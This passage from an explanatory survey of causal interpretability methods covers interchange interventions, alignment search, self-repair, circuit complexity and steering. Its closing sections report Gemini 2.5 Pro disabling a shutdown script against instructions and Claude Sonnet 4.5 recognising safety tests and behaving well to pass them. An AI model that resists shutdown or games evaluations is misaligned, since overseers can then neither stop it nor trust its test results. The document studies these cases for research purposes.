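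Beckers and Halpern think this definition is too permissive. If two unrelated models each have a single possible input and allow no interventions, each counts as an exact transformation of the other, because every state of one can be mapped to the only state that occurs in the other. Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in several steps. The condition must hold for any distribution of inputs, τ must determine ω, and every state of the simple model must correspond to some state of the detailed one. Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, divides the detailed model's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the simple model, plus a leftover group that the simple model leaves out.

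Geiger and colleagues (2025) build on constructive abstraction. They show that one can always reach the simple model in three steps: drop some variables, merge others into groups, and merge values that make no difference. They illustrate the last step with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson made it peck is misleading, because it would also have pecked at scarlet.

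### Swapping one state in a sum of three digits

To test whether a simple model fits a trained network, researchers use interchange interventions. The operation is the activation patching of the first section, but here the simple model predicts in advance what the network will output. Geiger and colleagues explained the method in 2021 with a network that adds three digits. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third. The hypothesis is that the network does so too, and that a certain group of units, L, holds the sum of the first two. The test has four steps:

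1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), to which it answers 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Make the same swap in the simple model, by setting the sum of the first two digits to 9 and keeping the third digit at 3. The predicted answer is 12.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again with the stored activations at L, and see whether it answers 12.

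An answer of 12 would be encouraging, but L could still hold the sum of a pair other than the first two digits. All three digits go up by 3 between base and source, so replacing any two base digits with their source values adds 6. A source of (4, 0, 9) is much more informative.

| What L holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of first and second digits | 12 | 7 |
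| Sum of second and third digits | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of first and third digits | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of all three digits | 15 | 13 |
| First digit only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs of base and source. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair, the activations at L affect the answer as the sum of the first two digits would. A probe might still read the third digit from L. But if the third digit of the source never affects the answer after a swap, the network does not use L to carry that digit.

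Few real networks pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = number of swaps with the predicted output / number of swaps tested

The score depends on which swaps one tests. When base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. Suppose the hypothesis is that L holds the sum of the first two digits, but L actually holds only the first. The hypothesis will still predict the output correctly whenever base and source have the same second digit, which happens in a tenth of random pairs. In a task with only two possible answers, a wrong hypothesis can easily be right half the time.

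Swaps can also expose a simple model that matches every ordinary run. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

y1 = relu(x1 − x2)

y2 = relu(x2 − x1)

y3 = relu(x1 + x2)

output = (y1 + y2 + y3) / 2

They offer a simple model in which y1 and y2 together stand for the answer to "is the first number at least as large as the second?", and the output is the first number if so and the second if not. This seems to be a mistake. With (5, 3) as the base and (1, 4) as the source, the answer is swapped to "no" and the simple model predicts an output of 3. In the network, y1 and y2 become 0 and 3 while y3 stays at 8, so the output is 5.5. Together, y1 and y2 carry the size of the difference between the two numbers. A simple model with that variable predicts (5 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5.5, which matches the network.

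In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to language, training two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained words such as "every", "some" and "not". The network based on BERT got 88 percent right, and an older type of network got 46 percent. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic used to label the sentences, but revealed no such structure in the older one.

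*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returned to sums of three numbers, using the smallest GPT-2. The paper considers five states that GPT-2 might be in at a given layer. It may still hold the three numbers separately, have added one of the three possible pairs, or have added all three. The paper then compares simple models of these states with GPT-2 layer by layer. It uses the task to show that when a simple model is only partly faithful to the network, its middling accuracy is hard to interpret, because the model may be roughly right on all inputs or exactly right on some and wrong on the rest.

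### Learning where a variable is

In the three-digit example the researcher had already guessed which units to swap. Trying every group of units is rarely possible, and no group may work, because the variable may be spread over units that also carry something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that works out whether two statements are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, and rounded parameters, it is

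H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The network returns "true" when O is above zero, and it is right on all four inputs. Suppose H1 stands for the first statement and H2 for the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first statement makes both statements true, so the network should return "true". But copying H1 = 0.60 from the source gives O = 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network returns "false".

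The hypothesis about what the network computes is right, and only the choice of variables is wrong. The parameters rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so we can rotate them back:

R1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2

R2 = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2

Apart from rounding, R1 equals x1 and R2 equals x2. Copying R1 instead of H1 from the source, and then rotating back to the original units, gives H1 = 0.60 and H2 = 1.28. O is now 0.08, and the network's answer is "true".

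In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search as a method for finding one. The researcher writes down the simple model, picks a layer, and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. A program then starts with some rotation, carries out many swaps in the rotated coordinates, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the simple model's predictions. It adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors and repeats. This is the same kind of procedure that trains a network, except that it adjusts the rotation and leaves the network's parameters fixed.

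Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The simple model first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. The search found a rotation with an accuracy of 100 percent.

It also reached 100 percent on a language model that judged sentences differing in a single word, where the variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer analysis, Geiger and colleagues found that the coordinates for this variable held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. Swapping both identities also changes the relation, so every intervention had the predicted effect. They could not split the variables in this way in the equality network. A perfect score therefore does not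 by itself show that a network has computed the hypothesized variable, because the network may only have stored the information needed to compute it later.

### Units, heads, directions and sparse features

Distributed alignment search looks for directions, but researchers also work with other candidates for variables.

| Candidate | How researchers find it | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
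| Units | They are listed in the code | Each unit has one role |
| Attention heads | They are listed in the code | Training divided the work along the lines the designers drew |
| Directions | A search guided by a hypothesis or by labelled examples | A concept corresponds to the same straight direction, or a few of them, on every input |
| Sparse features | A second network learns them from activations alone | Only a few concepts matter for any one input, and the learned features match them |

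Units are the least promising of these for abstract concepts because one unit often represents several, as researchers have known since the 1980s. Directions rely on a weaker assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, but it may also fail. Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 study in which some simple recurrent networks stored information in onion-like layers that no rotation could separate.

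They require only that one can set the variables separately. Setting two different variables should give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice should leave it at the second value. Heads pass this test, as do directions at right angles, but overlapping directions do not. For example, suppose the activations are (0, 0) and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the amount along the first direction to 1 gives (1, 0). Then setting the amount along the second to 0 gives (0.64, −0.48), which reduces the amount along the first to 0.64. In the opposite order, the amount along the first ends at 1.

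A sparse autoencoder learns sparse features by approximating each set of activations as the sum of a few entries from a long list of directions. Researchers do not have to name a concept beforehand, so they may find variables they would not have thought of. The list usually has more directions than there are units, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles. Joshi and colleagues add that even if a list rebuilds the activations well, other lists might do so too. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature and then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such scores could be high even for random structure.

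Allowing any map, including nonlinear ones, makes it easier for a wrong hypothesis to pass, and there are proofs of how severe this problem can be. The theory also provides no way to choose between maps that pass. Rubenstein and colleagues say that they have no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and that there is no such thing as a "correct" model.

### Variation that makes a variable recoverable

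Researchers in causal representation learning assume that unknown variables produced the data through an unknown function, and ask what the data must be like for them to recover those variables. Joshi and colleagues, who recommend this approach for networks, stress that recovery is impossible without further assumptions.

Suppose, for instance, that two activations depend on the sentiment s and the topic t of a text:

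a1 = s + t

a2 = s − t

If s and t are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then so do a1 and a2, apart from their scale. Even with unlimited texts, the activations would not show whether the variables behind them are s and t or a1 and a2 themselves.

Pairs of texts that differ only in sentiment or only in topic would help. Raising only the sentiment by 1 changes the activations by (1, 1), and changing only the topic changes them by (1, −1). With enough such pairs, the changes lie along two lines, which are the directions for sentiment and topic. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that uses such pairs, the sparse shift autoencoder, which needs no labels for what changed in each pair. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their names, order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always rise together in the data, every change lies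 along (2, 0), and the method finds a single blend of the two.

They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet shows the difference. Similarly, the variables we can find in a network depend on the texts and interventions we try.

This advice helps a researcher who is about to collect data decide which pairs of texts she needs. Causal abstraction offers no such guidance, and it can only test variables that she or some other method has proposed. But the guarantees of causal representation learning depend on assumptions about how the data arose, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether these hold in practice. Recovering a variable from activations also does not show that the network uses it, any more than a successful probe does. A researcher who has found a direction for sentiment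 would still have to swap the value along that direction between texts and check whether the output changes as predicted.

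## The view that networks repeat the problems of experiments on brains

Neuroscientists damaged, silenced and stimulated parts of nervous systems long before anyone patched a language model. Some of them attribute their difficulties less to crude instruments than to the nervous system itself, in which many parts interact and several may do the same job. Trained networks share these features. If these neuroscientists are right, a network researcher can choose sensible variables, remove one with perfect precision, and still learn little about what it does.

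### Better instruments

The oldest intervention on the brain is the lesion, damage from a stroke, an accident or surgery. Researchers also stimulate brains with electrodes or magnetic pulses. In optogenetics, used mostly on animals, they insert a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch those neurons on or off with a lamp or laser.

| | Lesion | Electrical or magnetic stimulation | Optogenetics | Ablation or patching |
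|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Destroys whatever tissue the damage reaches | Affects many neighbouring cells at once | Reaches chosen types of cell in one region | Changes one activation at one token |
| Reversibility | Permanent | Usually wears off | Usually ends soon after the light goes off | Complete, since the parameters do not change |
| Side effects | Distant regions change, and the brain may reorganise | Activity spreads along connections | Connected cells respond, and the light can heat tissue | Later activations change, but only through known equations |
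| Same subject again | One comparison of before and after | Many trials, on a subject who tires and learns | Many trials, never from exactly the same state | The same run, as often as one likes |

The network researcher has the advantage in every row, but the third row contains a similarity. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes diaschisis, in which local brain damage changes activity in distant regions, even ones with no direct connection to the damaged site. Ablating a network component similarly changes activity in later layers. A change in the output may therefore come from the loss of the component or from the way other components responded to the loss.

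Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, mention a further complication in brains, where healthy regions can take over the work of damaged ones. A network can't relearn anything during an experiment, because its parameters stay fixed. If it compensates for an ablation, it does so within the same run, using equations it already had.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

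Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would explain a system that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up phases of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

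Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. At most 385 mattered for some games but not others. A neuroscientist who found similar results in a brain might reason that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialized for that game. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it happens to need one of those operations to start.

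Recording the chip's activity did not help much either. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they examined had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness.

Jonas and Kording had access to every connection and voltage in the chip and could run unlimited experiments, but the standard analyses still did not lead them to the registers, adders and decoders that engineering students learn about. This is good evidence that access alone does not bring understanding, but weaker evidence about what a careful experimenter could do with that access. They acknowledge that the lesion results might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. A network researcher can choose inputs with this in mind, such as prompts that differ in one word.

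Jonas and Kording also say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. Interchange interventions are such tests. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could change the stored values of its two inputs and check whether the output matched the predicted sum. But Jonas and Kording knew that a processor contains adders, whereas nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model.

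### A harmless lesion that contains a harmful one

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied the same question using a neural network instead of the chip. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, using an algorithm that changed which units were connected as well as how strongly. The network received 12 numbers that summarised two frames of the game, and chose among six actions. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,652 for people.

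They first removed each neuron and each connection separately. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference to the score, but cutting its connection to itself, one of its 11 connections, did more harm than any other single cut in the network.

Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". An input neuron labelled −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting this self-connection makes neuron 0 so active that the player freezes. Removing the whole neuron also removes the excitation, so the player carries on as before. Cutting both the self-connection and the input from −4 also leaves the player unaffected. Neuroscientists call this pattern the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion partly or fully restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted.

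Fakhar and Hilgetag accounted for joint damage by calculating Shapley values, a measure from game theory. A component's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that component is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the components to an empty network. There are far too many orders to try, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000.

The calculation is short if only the self-connection and the input from −4 can be missing. The score is 1 if the player acts and 0 if it freezes.

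| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Self-connection only | 1 |
| Input from −4 only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

If the self-connection joins first, the score stays at 1. If it joins second, the score rises from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is ½. The input lowers the score from 1 to 0 if it joins first and makes no difference if it joins second, so its value is −½. The real network gave the same signs, and neuron 0 ranked as most important.

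Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing one element at a time gives biased results, but it seems fairer to say that the two methods measure different things. Removing the input from the intact network changes nothing, even though its Shapley value of −½ might suggest that the network would play better without it. Shapley values average over damaged networks, most of which nobody will ever use. Neither ranking explained why the player froze. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the reason by following the activity of a few neurons during a game.

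Their study also shows that agreement between measures can mislead. The removals that did the most damage to the score also tended to change the correlations among the neurons the most. A researcher who removed only one element at a time would have taken this agreement as confirmation of a ranking that put neuron 0 near the bottom.

### Backups and simultaneous causes

Redundancy can hide a component even more thoroughly. Here is a network with one input and two units:

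a = x

b = relu(x − a)

y = a + b

With x = 1, a is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Ablating b doesn't change y. Ablating a doesn't change y either, because b, a backup that becomes active only when a fails, rises from 0 to 1. Ablating both lowers y to 0.

The earlier example of overdetermination, where the output is the larger of two units, gives the same results if both units equal x. The table compares it with the backup network for x = 1.

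| Intervention | Backup | Two causes at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| a set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a set to 0, b held at its ordinary value | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row, which measures the direct effect of a with b as the mediator, differs between the two networks. In the first network, b is ordinarily 0, so holding it there keeps the backup from activating. In the second, b is ordinarily 1, and holding it there is enough to keep the output at 1.

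Philosophers use the term "preemption" for the pattern with a backup. Mueller distinguishes it from overdetermination with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit the bottle at the same time, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Both patterns are awkward for David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation. In Lewis's sense, an event E depends on an event C if E would not have happened without C. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because the bottle would have shattered anyway. Lewis therefore also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E. This helps if Billy throws only when Suzy doesn't, but not if both of them throw. In the first case, once Suzy's rock is in the air and Billy has stayed put, the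 shattering depends on the rock's flight, which depended on her throw.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed holding some of the other variables fixed while changing the suspected cause. Halpern's later version of the definition allows them to be fixed only at their actual values. The last row of the table is a test of this kind, by which a is a cause in the first network. In the second network, a does not pass the test alone, but a and b pass it together.

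Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the first cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. In the network above, ablation misses both, because the backup replaces everything *a* contributed. His claim is right when the backup replaces only part of that contribution.

These examples also show why researchers should distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Patching the component from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run. Neither unit is necessary in either network. But copying a = 1 from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = 0 raises y from 0 to 1 in both networks, so a is sufficient. If y were the smaller of a and b, with both equal to x, each unit would be necessary and neither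 would be sufficient.

Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, by ablating active components and by forcing high activations into inactive ones. In the first network, copying b between runs changes nothing, because b is 0 in both, but forcing b to 1 when x = 0 raises y to 1. This shows that b can raise y, but not that it ever does so in an ordinary run.

### Self-repair in language models

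Researchers have found compensation of this kind in language models and call it self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a model and reported in *The Hydra Effect* that later parts of the model compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the same phenomenon in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Mueller counts both the Hydra effect and the "backup heads" that another group had found as preemption.

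McGrath and colleagues describe a second way an ablation can fail to change the output. Let u be the input, let a component x normally equal u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the contribution of later components.

- With self-repair, f is 0 as long as x has its ordinary value, and becomes u otherwise. Setting x to 0 leaves y at u.
- With erasure, f is always −x. Setting x to 0 leaves y at 0, where it was before.

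Researchers can easily mistake partial erasure for a backup. Suppose one layer adds 1 to some quantity, and the next layer subtracts 40 percent of whatever the first one added. Ablating the first layer lowers the total by only 0.6. They might think a backup supplied the other 0.4, when the second layer had actually stopped subtracting it.

More recent measurements suggest that layers routinely subtract from one another's contributions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to a model's internal state and what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 if two contributions point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2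 for neighbouring layers and mostly around zero or positive for layers further apart. GPT-2, the subject of much early patching work, was one of the two exceptions.

Two layers could have opposite contributions merely because both respond to the same word, so Patrawala and colleagues also intervened, multiplying a layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 before it reached the next layer. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output sometimes reversed to point in the direction of the missing contribution, most often early in the network. A further analysis indicated that the next layer cancelled some parts of the contribution almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

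The change in direction looks like the effect of a backup. Patrawala and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because removing or doubling a contribution puts the model in states that do not occur in normal use, and the compensation may be unrelated to the ordinary correction. They also measured the next layer's response, not the model's answers, so the experiment does not show how much of the model's behaviour survives.

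Simultaneous causes are harder to document. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated them in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. A cut-off can still exclude all of these components. If 100 heads each contribute 1 percent of an effect, a researcher who keeps only heads that contribute at least 2 percent will keep none.

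### Arrows that do not add up to a path

Cancellation also makes diagrams of circuits hard to read. Consider

b = 2a

c = −2a

y = b + c

Changing a changes b, and changing b while c stays fixed changes the output y. But changing a never changes y, because its effects through b and c cancel. A diagram with arrows from a to b and from b to y would wrongly suggest that a influences y. The hiker who ducked under the boulder is the same kind of example.

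Mueller cites conditions from Halpern under which dependences do form a chain. If C depends on B, it is enough that each possible value of B can be produced by some value of A, and that every path from A to C goes through B. Single units rarely meet the second condition. In a simple layered network, two units with three layers of 1,000 units between them are connected by a billion paths. The complete state of a language model between two layers does meet the condition, since everything later layers receive passes through it, but that state is far too large and mixed to be a helpful variable.

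Mueller advises reading each arrow as a claim about only the two components it connects. He also wants researchers to keep some components that a search based only on the output would miss, like those he found in Pythia 70M. But keeping all such components would soon make the diagram as unreadable as the network.

### The cost of testing groups

Ablating every possible group of components could reveal every backup and every set of simultaneous causes, but there are too many groups to test, even though each run takes little compute. The 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of any size. Testing every subset would take roughly 7 × 10²⁹ years at a million tests per second.

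A greedy search is much faster. It picks the component with the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the one that increases the effect most. Vig and colleagues used such a search on GPT-2, and Mueller considers it a reasonable compromise. But the search can only start from a component that has a visible effect on its own. In both of the redundant networks above, ablating either unit alone has no effect, so a greedy search by ablation could not start.

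Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, give mathematical reasons to doubt that some cleverer method would always work. One problem they study is to decide, given a network, an input and a number u, whether some circuit of at most u units gives the same output on that input when the rest of the network is removed. They prove that this problem is NP-hard. If a method always solved it in a time that grew only as a fixed power of the network's size, there would also be fast methods for a huge class of other problems, which most computer scientists believe is not the case.

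One of the proofs turns a famous hard problem into a question about circuits. A clique is a group of people who all know one another, and nobody has a fast way to decide whether a large population contains a clique of a given size. Adolfi and colleagues construct a four-layer network with one unit for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and two more. They choose the parameters so that a circuit of

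k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

units is sufficient exactly when there is a clique of k people. For a clique of three, the circuit has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 units. So anyone who could always find small circuits quickly could also find cliques quickly.

The proofs assume that the searcher knows all the parameters and can run any experiment, so better access would not help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already made a similar argument about circuits in brains. Looking only for small circuits in narrow networks does not remove the difficulty, nor does accepting approximate answers in the senses that Adolfi and colleagues define.

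Some more modest questions are easy. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes quasi-minimal circuits, which are sufficient for the behaviour and contain at least one unit known to be indispensable to the circuit, but may also contain superfluous ones. Finding one is quick because the whole network produces the behaviour and an empty one does not, so removing units in any fixed order must stop the behaviour at some point. Repeatedly halving the range locates such a point in about eight tests for 144 heads.

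These are worst-case results about multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of language models. They rule out a fast search method that works on every network, but they don't show how hard any particular network is to search. The proofs use networks whose parameters were chosen to make the search hard, and training may produce networks that are easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues think the poor record of existing search methods suggests that trained networks are hard to search too, but that record could have other explanations, such as different choices of ablation.

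### Estimating patches from slopes

Even testing components one at a time becomes expensive when there are millions of them. Attribution patching replaces the separate patched runs with an estimate. For a component with activation a, and a score g,

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) × slope of g with respect to a

where the slope is how fast the score changes as one nudges a in the corrupted run. The procedure that computes slopes during training can produce them for all components in a single backward pass. The researcher therefore needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components there are.

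The estimate is exact if the score is a straight-line function of a, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose g = relu(a − 0.5), and a is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean one. Patching raises g from 0 to 0.5, but the slope at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero.

A refinement, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two runs. The slopes at a = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their average, 0.5, gives the right answer here. The EAP-IG method applies this idea to the connections between components. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAP-IG as the state-of-the-art intervention-based method for finding circuits. But according to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a study from the previous year found that EAP-IG circuits changed markedly when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

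Researchers can check the top candidates with real patches, which removes false positives but doesn't recover components that the estimate missed. More accurate estimates don't solve the problem of redundancy either. In the backup network with x = 1, as a falls from 1 to 0, its direct contribution to y falls at the same rate as b rises. The averaged slope is therefore zero, which correctly predicts that ablating a doesn't change y. The method then misses a, just as a real ablation would.

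### Holding the rest of the network still

Those who consider networks the easiest systems to study have a good reply to much of this. No surgeon can remove one brain region while keeping another at exactly the activity it would have had without the operation. Researchers who study joint damage in people mostly have to work with the combinations that illness causes. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016) applies Shapley values to stroke patients, dividing the brain into 16 regions. This division allows 65,536 combinations of damage, most of which will never occur among any hospital's patients.

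In a network, one can look for the backups of a particular head as follows:

1. Run the network normally and store all activations.
2. Ablate the head and let the later heads respond.
3. Ablate it again, but hold the later heads at their stored values. If the output falls further than in step 2, those heads were compensating.
4. Let the later heads respond one at a time, to see which of them restores the output.

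For all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, the last step requires at most one run per pair of heads, or 10,296 runs for each prompt. This takes little compute and would identify any head that can act as a backup on its own.

The procedure can fail when two later heads restore the output only if both respond. Releasing them one at a time would then reveal neither, so the researcher would have to go back to testing groups. The procedure also misses simultaneous causes, because they do not respond to the ablation. She has to look for those by patching clean activations into a corrupted run. Holding many heads at stored values may also create combinations of activations that no input would produce.

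Whether a researcher should care about a backup depends on her goal. In the first redundant network, b is zero on every ordinary run with a positive input, so an account of how the network normally produces its output can leave b out. But an engineer who wants to remove that output by ablating a has to take b into account.

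## The view that prediction and control are enough

Whether a backup matters depends on the researcher's goal, and pragmatists about interpretability judge every causal claim about a network that way. They think such a claim is justified if it lets people predict or change the network's behaviour on a task that matters, even if it doesn't identify the one true mechanism. A pragmatist can admit that nobody has found the right variables or all the backups and still claim to know something useful.

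### From reverse engineering to tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. One reason was self-repair, which in their experience prevents causal interventions from giving clean results. Another was their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations, but afterwards they could not say how a given error affected the features' usefulness. They learned more from testing the prediction that probes built on sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better. That prediction seems to have been mostly false.

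They now judge their work by proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal they cannot test yet, usually one about more capable AI systems. A proxy task can still test whether researchers understand a model. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A proxy task can even be a single prediction. For example, if one direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them.

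The team does not insist on looking inside the network. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of mathematics problems when it was told that the computer would shut it down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it, though the behavior could look like self-preservation. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Changing the prompt is also an intervention, and it supported a causal claim without access to activations.

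### Precedents in philosophy and medicine

Joshi and colleagues cite the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Angela Potochnik among the precursors of this attitude. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen argued that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that one can accept a theory without believing its claims about what can't be observed. This fits networks awkwardly, since a researcher can observe every activation but doesn't know which grouping of them to use. Potochnik's position is closer to that of the pragmatists. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), she argued that scientists knowingly use false simplifications because these help people grasp causal patterns, and that which patterns are worth grasping depends on what people want to do.

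In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to networks. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one step in a larger mechanism, or ask how ion channels in the cell produce the firing, and neither level is more truly the mechanism. They conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their position is milder than Google DeepMind's because they still want researchers to look for mechanisms.

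Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that an explanation can match a network's outputs without matching how the network produces them. For example, a program that adds a and b and then squares the sum always gives the same output as one that computes a² + 2ab + b². Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. A pragmatist could answer that the difference between the two programs also affects predictions. Only the first program stores a value for a + b, so only in that program can someone overwrite the value and predict the new output.

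Doctors routinely use treatments that nobody can fully explain. Regulators in the United States approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. A good trial can show that the drug helps, but it covers only certain patients, doses and outcomes. Knowing the mechanism could help a doctor whose patient has an unusual illness or takes a drug that nobody has tested with lithium.

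### Adding a direction to the activations

The pragmatists' favourite intervention is steering, which shifts a network's activations along a chosen direction:

new activations = old activations + α · v

Here v is the direction, or steering vector, and α sets the strength of the steering. The later layers then run as usual. To find v, a researcher can run the model on two contrasting texts, such as "this is a test" and "this is real", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Steering adds a fixed amount to the existing activation rather than overwriting it with a stored value, as patching does, so the researcher can apply the same vector to any prompt.

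Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (3, 2) on a text about a test and (1, 1) on a text about a real situation. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 1). On a new prompt the activations are (3, 4), and subtracting the vector gives (1, 3). Suppose also that the first unit registers whether the situation is a test, the second registers how strongly the model objects to causing harm, and the model misbehaves whenever the second is below 3.5. The model then behaves well before the steering and badly after it. Only the drop in the second unit caused this change, but the vector lowered both units because the two texts happened to differ in both. Someone who saw only the change in behaviour could wrongly conclude that the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test.

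Joshi and colleagues therefore take a successful steering experiment to show that researchers can change the model's behaviour on the tested prompts by adding the vector, but not that the vector corresponds to a variable the model ordinarily uses. The vector may blend several concepts, other vectors may work as well, and adding it may affect behaviour through pathways that matter little in normal operation. They would want to see the same vector work on other kinds of text and combine predictably with the rest of the model's computation.

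Someone who only wants to control a model's behavior can ignore most of this, but it becomes a problem when researchers use steering to find out why a model did something.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its safety tests

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when it assessed its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The tests put a model in invented situations and measure how often it acts in a misaligned way, for instance by deceiving or blackmailing someone. The rate unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that the model became more aware of evaluations over the later stages of training, and that sparse features related to evaluations became active more often.

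Anthropic's researchers used steering to try to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. They built steering vectors from sparse features and from contrasting sentences, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The most effective vector, which came from a single pair of prompts, raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to roughly 8 percent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the case as representative of pragmatic research. The experiment showed the assessors behaviour that their tests had missed, although it did not explain how the model recognised tests.

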